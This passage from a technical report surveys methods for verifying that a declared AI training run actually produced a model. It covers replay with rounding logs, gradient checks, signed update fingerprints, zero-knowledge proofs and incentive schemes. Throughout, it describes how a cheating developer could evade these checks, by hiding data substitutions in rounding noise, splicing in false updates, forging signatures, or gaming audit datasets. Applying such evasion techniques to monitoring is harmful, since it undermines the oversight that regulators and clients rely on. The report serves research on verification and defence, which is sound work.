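The log's size is the larger obstacle. For GPT-2, the log took about 20 megabytes per 512-token step. At that rate per token, the 8.8-billion-token GPT-2 run of Choi and colleagues would need more than 300 terabytes. Nearly all of this storage is unnecessary, since the Verifier had to correct only about 20 to 25 results per step, but nobody yet knows how to predict which ones.

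The alternative is to fix the order of every sum, as Donaghy and colleagues did for OPEN-1B at about five times the cost of optimized training. Large developers have their own reasons to want reproducible results. *DeepSeek V4*, on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes program libraries that make results bitwise reproducible across training and inference (the use of a finished model). According to *DeepSeek V4 Infra* (2026), this matters for debugging and for consistency in the later stages of training. A common way of splitting work among a chip's processors changes the order of additions, so DeepSeek wrote replacement routines. If developers adopt deterministic training for such reasons, verification may add little further cost. However, deterministic settings usually guarantee a match only on the same type of chip, so the Verifier would need hardware like the Prover's.

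Exact replay removes the error margin that the attacks on a fixed tolerance exploited. It also exposes the small data substitutions that Suliman and colleagues found could be hidden by bfloat16 noise. It provides no information about segments that the Verifier doesn't replay, and a second genuine training path to the same weights would still pass.

The rounding log introduces a smaller weakness. A Prover that knows which chip the Verifier uses can find the n results where the two chips might round differently, and choose among up to 2ⁿ versions of the model. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the Prover can't use this to plant a backdoor of its choice, because every version still follows the agreed data and settings, but they left a full analysis to future work. In their scenario, a client hires a company to train a model and later suspects it of cheating. An auditor then repeats the whole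 run and uses binary search over hashes of the checkpoints to find the first disagreement. With 100,000 checkpoints, that takes about 17 comparisons.

### Comparing gradients instead of weights

Su and colleagues accept inexact replay but compare gradients instead of weights, because a low learning rate can shrink a manipulation until it barely shows in the weights. In their system, OVIG, the Verifier replays a segment and computes the gradient on the same batch of data at both its own end point and the Prover's. It then examines the whole spread of differences between the two gradients, from smallest to largest, because an average could hide a large change in a few entries.

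OVIG sets its limits by measuring the differences between honest replays on different chips and multiplying them by three for safety. Su and colleagues tested four shortcuts on language, image-classification and image-generation models: dropping one of every ten portions of a batch, reusing old gradients, computing at lower precision than declared, and altering the inputs. OVIG rejected every tampered segment, and the differences were typically hundreds to millions of times the limit.

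Another experiment tested a Prover that knew the limits and made the largest manipulation that would still pass. It targeted the 100 examples where the model's first and second choices were closest, which are the easiest answers to flip. With no check, it flipped 86 of them on Qwen3-4B and all 100 on each of two classifiers. Under OVIG it flipped none, even with 2,000-step segments. At that length, the old weight comparison let all 100 manipulations through on Qwen3-4B.

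These success rates apply to segments that the Verifier opens. Su and colleagues estimate that having a committee of five replay 5% of the segments adds 14.3% to the computation. At that rate, a Prover that tampers with one segment still escapes 95% of the time. The 14.3% estimate is for fine-tuning 24.9 million of the model's four billion weights with a simple optimizer, and it leaves out the computation needed to set the limits. The study does not cover attacks on the optimizer state. The adversary is again a hired company that must follow a task and dataset the model's owner published in advance, whereas a regulator would face a Prover that chose its own data.

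### A fingerprint of every update

Liu and Sharma designed Training Witnesses for a developer with full control of the training software and data, which brings it closer to Shavit's problem. At every update, a program on the developer's machine records hashes of the data and the optimizer state, together with a sketch of the weights. To make the sketch, it multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix with far fewer columns and hashes the result. The program adds each entry to a signed chain. Each update has a 1% chance of being replayed by the program on the spot, and the random draw happens only after the developer has committed to the update's outcome.

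If the sketch keeps l numbers for each row of a weight matrix, any change to a row that leaves the sketch intact must alter at least l + 1 weights, so small edits are hard to hide. On a 2.02-billion-weight model split across two H100 processors, the system took at most 1.19 times the running time and 1.11 times the memory of ordinary training. In separate tests, Liu and Sharma inserted, removed and replaced data throughout the run, and almost always detected changes large enough for a poisoning attack. The changes were spread evenly, which makes them easier for random replay to catch.

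Their soundness theorem covers a record with at least k invalid updates. Leaving aside the negligible chance of breaking the cryptography, the probability that the Verifier accepts it is at most εᵏ, where

ε = 1 − p · g / N

Here p is the probability of replay, N is the number of weights, and g is the fewest weights a change must affect to leave the sketch intact. The bound is very weak for large models. With p = 1%, N = 2.02 billion and, for illustration, g = 100, 100,000 invalid updates could pass with a probability of up to 99.995%.

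The bound is weak because a replay compares the sketch, the optimizer state and only one randomly chosen weight. The bound therefore covers a Prover that edits the weights directly and leaves everything else intact. Undeclared data would normally change the optimizer state too, so any replay of that update should expose it. In that case, 300 invalid updates would all pass only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The measured detection rates for such cheating were close to the theory's predictions.

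Liu and Sharma tested direct edits on a model with 100 million weights. They searched for changes that would alter its behaviour on chosen sequences while preserving both its normal behaviour and the sketch. All the changes they found still moved the sketch by more than the rounding threshold. This is encouraging, but they tried only one family of search methods.

The system also depends on the program that signs the chain, which runs on the Prover's own computer. The theorem assumes that the Prover cannot forge this program's output. In practice, obfuscation protects the program by scrambling it so that nobody can easily extract its secret keys or change its behaviour. Liu and Sharma had an AI agent based on Kimi K3 try to produce a false record, and it failed after eight hours. They did not commission a professional security audit. A state that wanted to hide a training run could spend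 months on the same task, and a single forged signature key might undo every other safeguard. Cryptographic proofs could replace the obfuscated program, but they would require much more computation.

### Scale, independent attacks and reinforcement learning

The largest models in the experiments with cheating Provers have a few billion weights, and Su and colleagues updated only some of the weights in theirs. Srivastava and colleagues left training across several machines to future work, and Liu and Sharma used two processors. Frontier runs use thousands of chips, some of which fail and are replaced during the run. Training Witnesses counts an aborted attempt as a rejection, because a cheater could otherwise restart until the random checks missed its false updates. A large developer would need a secure way to resume after a crash that did not also allow such repeated attempts.

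The later defences have had little independent testing. Training Witnesses, OVIG and SciCheck all date from 2026, and the evidence for each comes mainly from its own designers. The original proof-of-learning protocol also resisted the attacks its designers tried, but other researchers broke it within a year.

The designs themselves have a gap for reinforcement learning, because Choi and colleagues' seed depends on a finished dataset. They can handle data that arrives in large batches by making a new seed for each batch, if the batch exists before training on it begins. In reinforcement learning, this would fix the order in which the model sees its own attempts, but a Prover could still write some of the attempts itself and present them as the model's.

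Training Witnesses could record such data at each update, but an update computed correctly from invented attempts would still pass. To rule this out, the Verifier would have to regenerate a sample of the attempts from the recorded weights and seeds and check their rewards. Bitwise reproducibility across training and inference, which DeepSeek has built for other purposes, would make the attempts easier to regenerate. When the model uses outside tools or websites, the Prover would also have to record their responses, and the Verifier would need a way to authenticate those records.

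## Formal guarantees from cryptography and incentives

Replay exposes only the false segments that the Verifier happens to check, and the evidence for most later defences comes from their designers' own experiments. In search of stronger guarantees, cryptographers build proofs that a cheating Prover has almost no chance of faking, and game theorists design rewards and penalties that make cheating unprofitable.

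### How a zero-knowledge proof of training works

A zero-knowledge proof of training convinces the Verifier that certain weights result from a stated training procedure, without revealing the weights or the data.

The Prover first commits to the data and the starting weights, usually with a Merkle tree. It hashes every item, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. The Prover publishes the root and can later show that an item belongs to the tree by revealing a short chain of hashes.

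The Prover then writes each training update as a list of equations in whole numbers. Fractions become fixed-point numbers, so 0.125 is stored as 125, counted in thousandths. Additions and multiplications translate directly, but other operations need extra equations. For example, many networks use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. To express ReLU, the Prover supplies an additional value b, and the equations require that b is 0 or 1, that the output is b times the input, and that b matches the input's sign (1 for positive, 0 for negative).

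Next, the Prover has to show that all the equations hold without making the Verifier redo the work. Freivalds' algorithm, which checks matrix products, shows how this is possible. Suppose the Prover claims that A·B = C for n×n matrices. Recomputing the product by the standard method takes about n³ multiplications. The Verifier can instead pick a random vector r and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes about n². If the arithmetic is modulo a prime p and even one entry of C is wrong, the check passes for at most one in p choices of r. With p around two billion, four repetitions reduce the chance of accepting a wrong C to less than 10⁻³⁷. Proof systems apply random checks of this kind to committed values that stay hidden.

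Finally, the Prover combines the proofs. Each new proof covers one more update and confirms that the previous proof was valid, so the last one covers the whole run.

A proof system is sound if a Prover with feasible computing power has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) describe a proof from such a system as a certificate that a particular program produced a particular output from a particular input.

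Soundness would solve two problems with replay. Whole-number arithmetic has no rounding noise, so the Verifier needs no tolerance. The proof also covers every update, so the Verifier doesn't have to sample segments, and hiding one false update is as hard as hiding a thousand. By contrast, under the theorem behind Training Witnesses, many false updates could go undetected in a large model. A developer could also keep its files private instead of sending them to Shavit's trusted cluster.

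However, the proof applies to fixed-point training, while developers train in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently. If a developer trained normally and then proved a fixed-point copy of the run, the proven weights would gradually diverge from those on the chip. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang consider this mismatch acceptable for checking a finished model's answers but not for checking how a model was trained.

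### What the proofs cost

An early system, zkDL, proved each update of a 16-layer network in less than a minute, with a proof under 20 kilobytes. Kaizen, from 2024, took 22 minutes per update for VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million weights, using batches of 16 images. It combined the updates into one proof, which was 1.36 megabytes however long the run and took the Verifier about a tenth of a second to check. Kaizen was 43 times faster than general-purpose methods of combining proofs.

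Newer systems handle larger models by proving only LoRA fine-tuning, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, VeriLoRA needs about 250 seconds per update for a model with 13 billion weights on an Nvidia A100 processor. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per update on 2,048 tokens, depending on the size of the added matrices. The combined proof is 4 to 6 megabytes and takes less than 0.2 seconds to check. Fixed-point arithmetic raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, by 2–3%. These times are a poor guide to how long it would take to prove training from scratch, in which every weight changes.

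The work of proving every update grows in proportion to the number of updates. To avoid this, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) instead prove that the final weights lie near an optimum of the training objective. This suits simple models with a single best solution, but a deep network has many good solutions, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. Even if the method worked for deep networks, it would not establish how training arrived at the weights, which is what Shavit's problem is about.

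Kaizen offers the best starting point for a rough estimate at frontier scale, because it proves updates to all the weights. Suppose that a frontier run consists of 100,000 updates to 405 billion weights, the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Assume also that:

- proving time grows in proportion to the number of weights;
- each batch still contains only 16 examples;
- the hardware is as fast as in the Kaizen tests, and the cost of combining proofs doesn't grow.

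The model is 40,500 times as large as VGG-11, so one update would take 40,500 times 22 minutes, or about 1.7 years. The whole run would take about 170,000 years on one machine, or about ten years if 16,384 machines shared the work perfectly. The true figure would be far higher because a frontier batch contains millions of tokens. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that existing methods would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000.

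### The 2026 proposal for frontier training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that this overhead comes from how existing systems are built. In the design they propose, the chips train in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and the proof checks selected parts of that actual computation.

Before training, the Prover commits to the data, the starting weights and a private description of the training procedure. During training, the chips hash six intermediate results in each layer at every step and add the hashes to a public chain. A device on the cables between machines hashes the network traffic. Without this independent record, the Prover could invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never happened.

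The Verifier later names a step and some random entries in its intermediate results. The Prover reruns the step and produces a proof that those entries match the earlier hashes and follow from the stated arithmetic. Freivalds' shortcut doesn't work here because computing A(Br) and Cr involves adding numbers in different orders, so the results round differently. The proof therefore has to check the sampled entries one multiplication at a time, at an estimated 90 constraints per multiplication. If an error affects 1% of all entries, the chance that a random sample of 4,605 misses it is about 10⁻²⁰.

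Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving a full step of a 405-billion-weight model would take about seven hours on 1,024 graphics processors and cost about $14,000. At that price, proving all 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times the assumed $100 million training budget. They therefore suggest running mostly small checks and proving only ten full steps, at a total cost of about $326,000.

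Sampling has the same weakness as random replay. If only one of the 100,000 steps is false, checking 1,000 of them finds it only 1% of the time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call their scheme "detection-grade" for this reason. It adds privacy and exact arithmetic, which replay lacks, but it does not prove every update.

This approach looks more promising for enforcing a limit on training compute. A developer that secretly used twice the declared data would have undeclared data in half its steps, so seven random checks would expose it with 99% probability. The network device would reveal extra steps by counting the exchanges between machines. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that such checks cost $15,000 to $25,000.

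They estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, until mid-2029, and would add about 2–10% to the cost of training. Only part of this estimate is based on measurements. Making a seven-billion-weight model train deterministically on eight H100 processors slowed it by 1.6–8.2%. This is far less than the fivefold increase for OPEN-1B, whose developers wanted identical results across different machines. The overhead could be higher for the largest models, which split each layer among several chips. Existing deterministic settings for communication between those chips reduce its bandwidth by 64–89%, and the proposed replacement doesn't exist yet.

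The proposal lists thirteen open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change, in native floating-point arithmetic. Nobody has done this for a language model with even a million weights, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that a fundamental obstacle to it would force a redesign. Other problems include matching network traffic to the model's internal values, building a trustworthy network device, and covering reinforcement learning and training across several sites. The basic design also excludes mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each token and include some of the largest models.

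Another difficulty is that chips sometimes flip a bit without warning. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect roughly 100 to 1,000 such errors in a run of ten million processor-hours, so an honest run would contain a few steps that fail an exact check. If the Verifier excuses those steps, a cheater could disguise deliberate changes as hardware faults.

### What a valid proof leaves open

Even a complete proof that was practical to generate would show only that a stated run leads to certain weights. For Shavit's purpose, the Verifier must also connect those weights to the chip's weight snapshot by proving that they produce the hash in the firmware's log. SHA-256 is fast on ordinary hardware but takes about 100 times as many constraints inside a proof as Poseidon, a hash designed for proofs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' figures imply that proving the SHA-256 hash of a full 810-gigabyte snapshot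 would take about a day on 1,024 processors. That is practical for occasional checks, and a single chip's shard would take much less time.

The proof also does not cover other runs, so a developer could prove a permitted run while training a forbidden model elsewhere. The Verifier would still have to inspect chips for unexplained snapshots. Soundness also does not rule out a second genuine path to the same weights, so the Verifier still needs early commitments and fixed seeds.

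A proof can also be correct but establish too little. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, studied protocols that use zero-knowledge proofs to certify a model's accuracy or fairness. They designed training data to produce a model that the protocol certified as more than 99% accurate on the audit data, although it was less than 30% accurate on new examples from the same source. The attack did not need to break the cryptography, because the protocol only proved how the model performed on one fixed dataset, which users would naturally take as evidence of its general behaviour.

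Luck and colleagues proposed stronger security definitions and a protocol template that provably meets them. Their attack concerns tests of finished models, not proofs of training, but a treaty could contain the same gap. Suppose a rule requires that a public classifier find no forbidden material in the training data. A developer could disguise the material so that the classifier misses it, then truthfully prove compliance.

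### Making cheating unprofitable

*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) aims for a weaker guarantee. A Prover may cheat successfully, but on average it earns less than it would by training honestly. The scheme is designed for a blockchain, a shared ledger whose participants in this case earn rewards for training models. The system assigns the random seed, so a Prover can't submit a model it already has. The Prover publishes a hash of the weights after each segment, and the Verifier then replays a few randomly chosen segments.

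Let M be the cost of training the whole run, R the reward for an accepted record and F the penalty for a rejected one. If a Prover trains only a share ρ of the segments, passes with probability Q and has no competitors, its average profit is

Q · R − (1 − Q) · F − ρ · M

The scheme is incentive-secure if this profit is highest when ρ = 1. If the reward is twice the training cost M and there is no penalty, an honest Prover earns M. A Prover that skips 10% of the segments saves 0.1M but passes ten random replays only about 35% of the time, so it loses about 0.2M on average.

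Because cheating saves so little, a few replays are enough. Zhao and colleagues proved that the number of replays needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of segments, and can stay constant if cheaters pay a penalty comparable to the reward. In tests on small image classifiers with 1,000 segments, replaying 50 of them took each Verifier 6.1% of the training time.

Verifiers also need incentives, because if nobody cheats, a Verifier can save money by approving every record without checking it. In Zhao and colleagues' scheme, the Prover therefore trains some segments with one of two alternative seeds. The Verifier earns a bonus for identifying which seed was used, which requires replaying the segment. Their analysis doesn't cover collusion between the Prover and Verifier.

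Cao, Doger and Ulukus (2025), in *SEDULity*, point out that one participant could still copy another's model in that scheme, because the seed doesn't depend on who is training. Their own scheme makes the seed depend on the participant and requires a deposit, which participants lose if random checks catch them cheating. They show that, with suitable settings, a participant who cares only about profit will train every segment honestly. They assume exact replay, which they suggest verifiers could achieve by using the same software or comparing only the leading digits. Comparing leading digits would still run into the rounding-boundary problem that Srivastava and colleagues needed a log to solve.

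Both schemes work because the cheater's only gain is the computation it saves. A developer that hides a forbidden model gains the model itself, and may willingly spend extra computation to get it. Let V be the model's value to the developer, and suppose that the developer loses the model if the Verifier catches it. Leaving aside the cost of computation, cheating then pays on average if

Q · V > (1 − Q) · F

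If one segment in 10,000 is false and the Verifier replays 300, the spoof passes 97% of the time, so the penalty would have to be more than 32 times the model's value to deter the developer. If the Verifier could detect the spoof 99% of the time, a penalty of just over 1% of the model's value would be enough. The Verifier can therefore deter a developer that values the model above any penalty, but only if detection is very likely, which requires a protocol that is hard to spoof.

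If a developer can keep the model after being caught, even certain detection deters cheating only when the penalty exceeds the model's full value. Penalties therefore cannot deter a state that values the model more than whatever it could lose from other countries' responses. A government has more power over a company within its borders, because it can close data centres and confiscate the weights.

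Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a Prover with outside motives may still find cheating worthwhile. For such cases, they bound the number of false segments that can go undetected. With 100,000 segments and 300 replays, the bound guarantees 95% detection only if more than about 2,000 segments are false. They also suggest limiting how far one segment can move the weights, so that a few false segments do little damage, but they leave the details to future work. This limit would not stop a splice if the Prover could spread the jump across enough segments.
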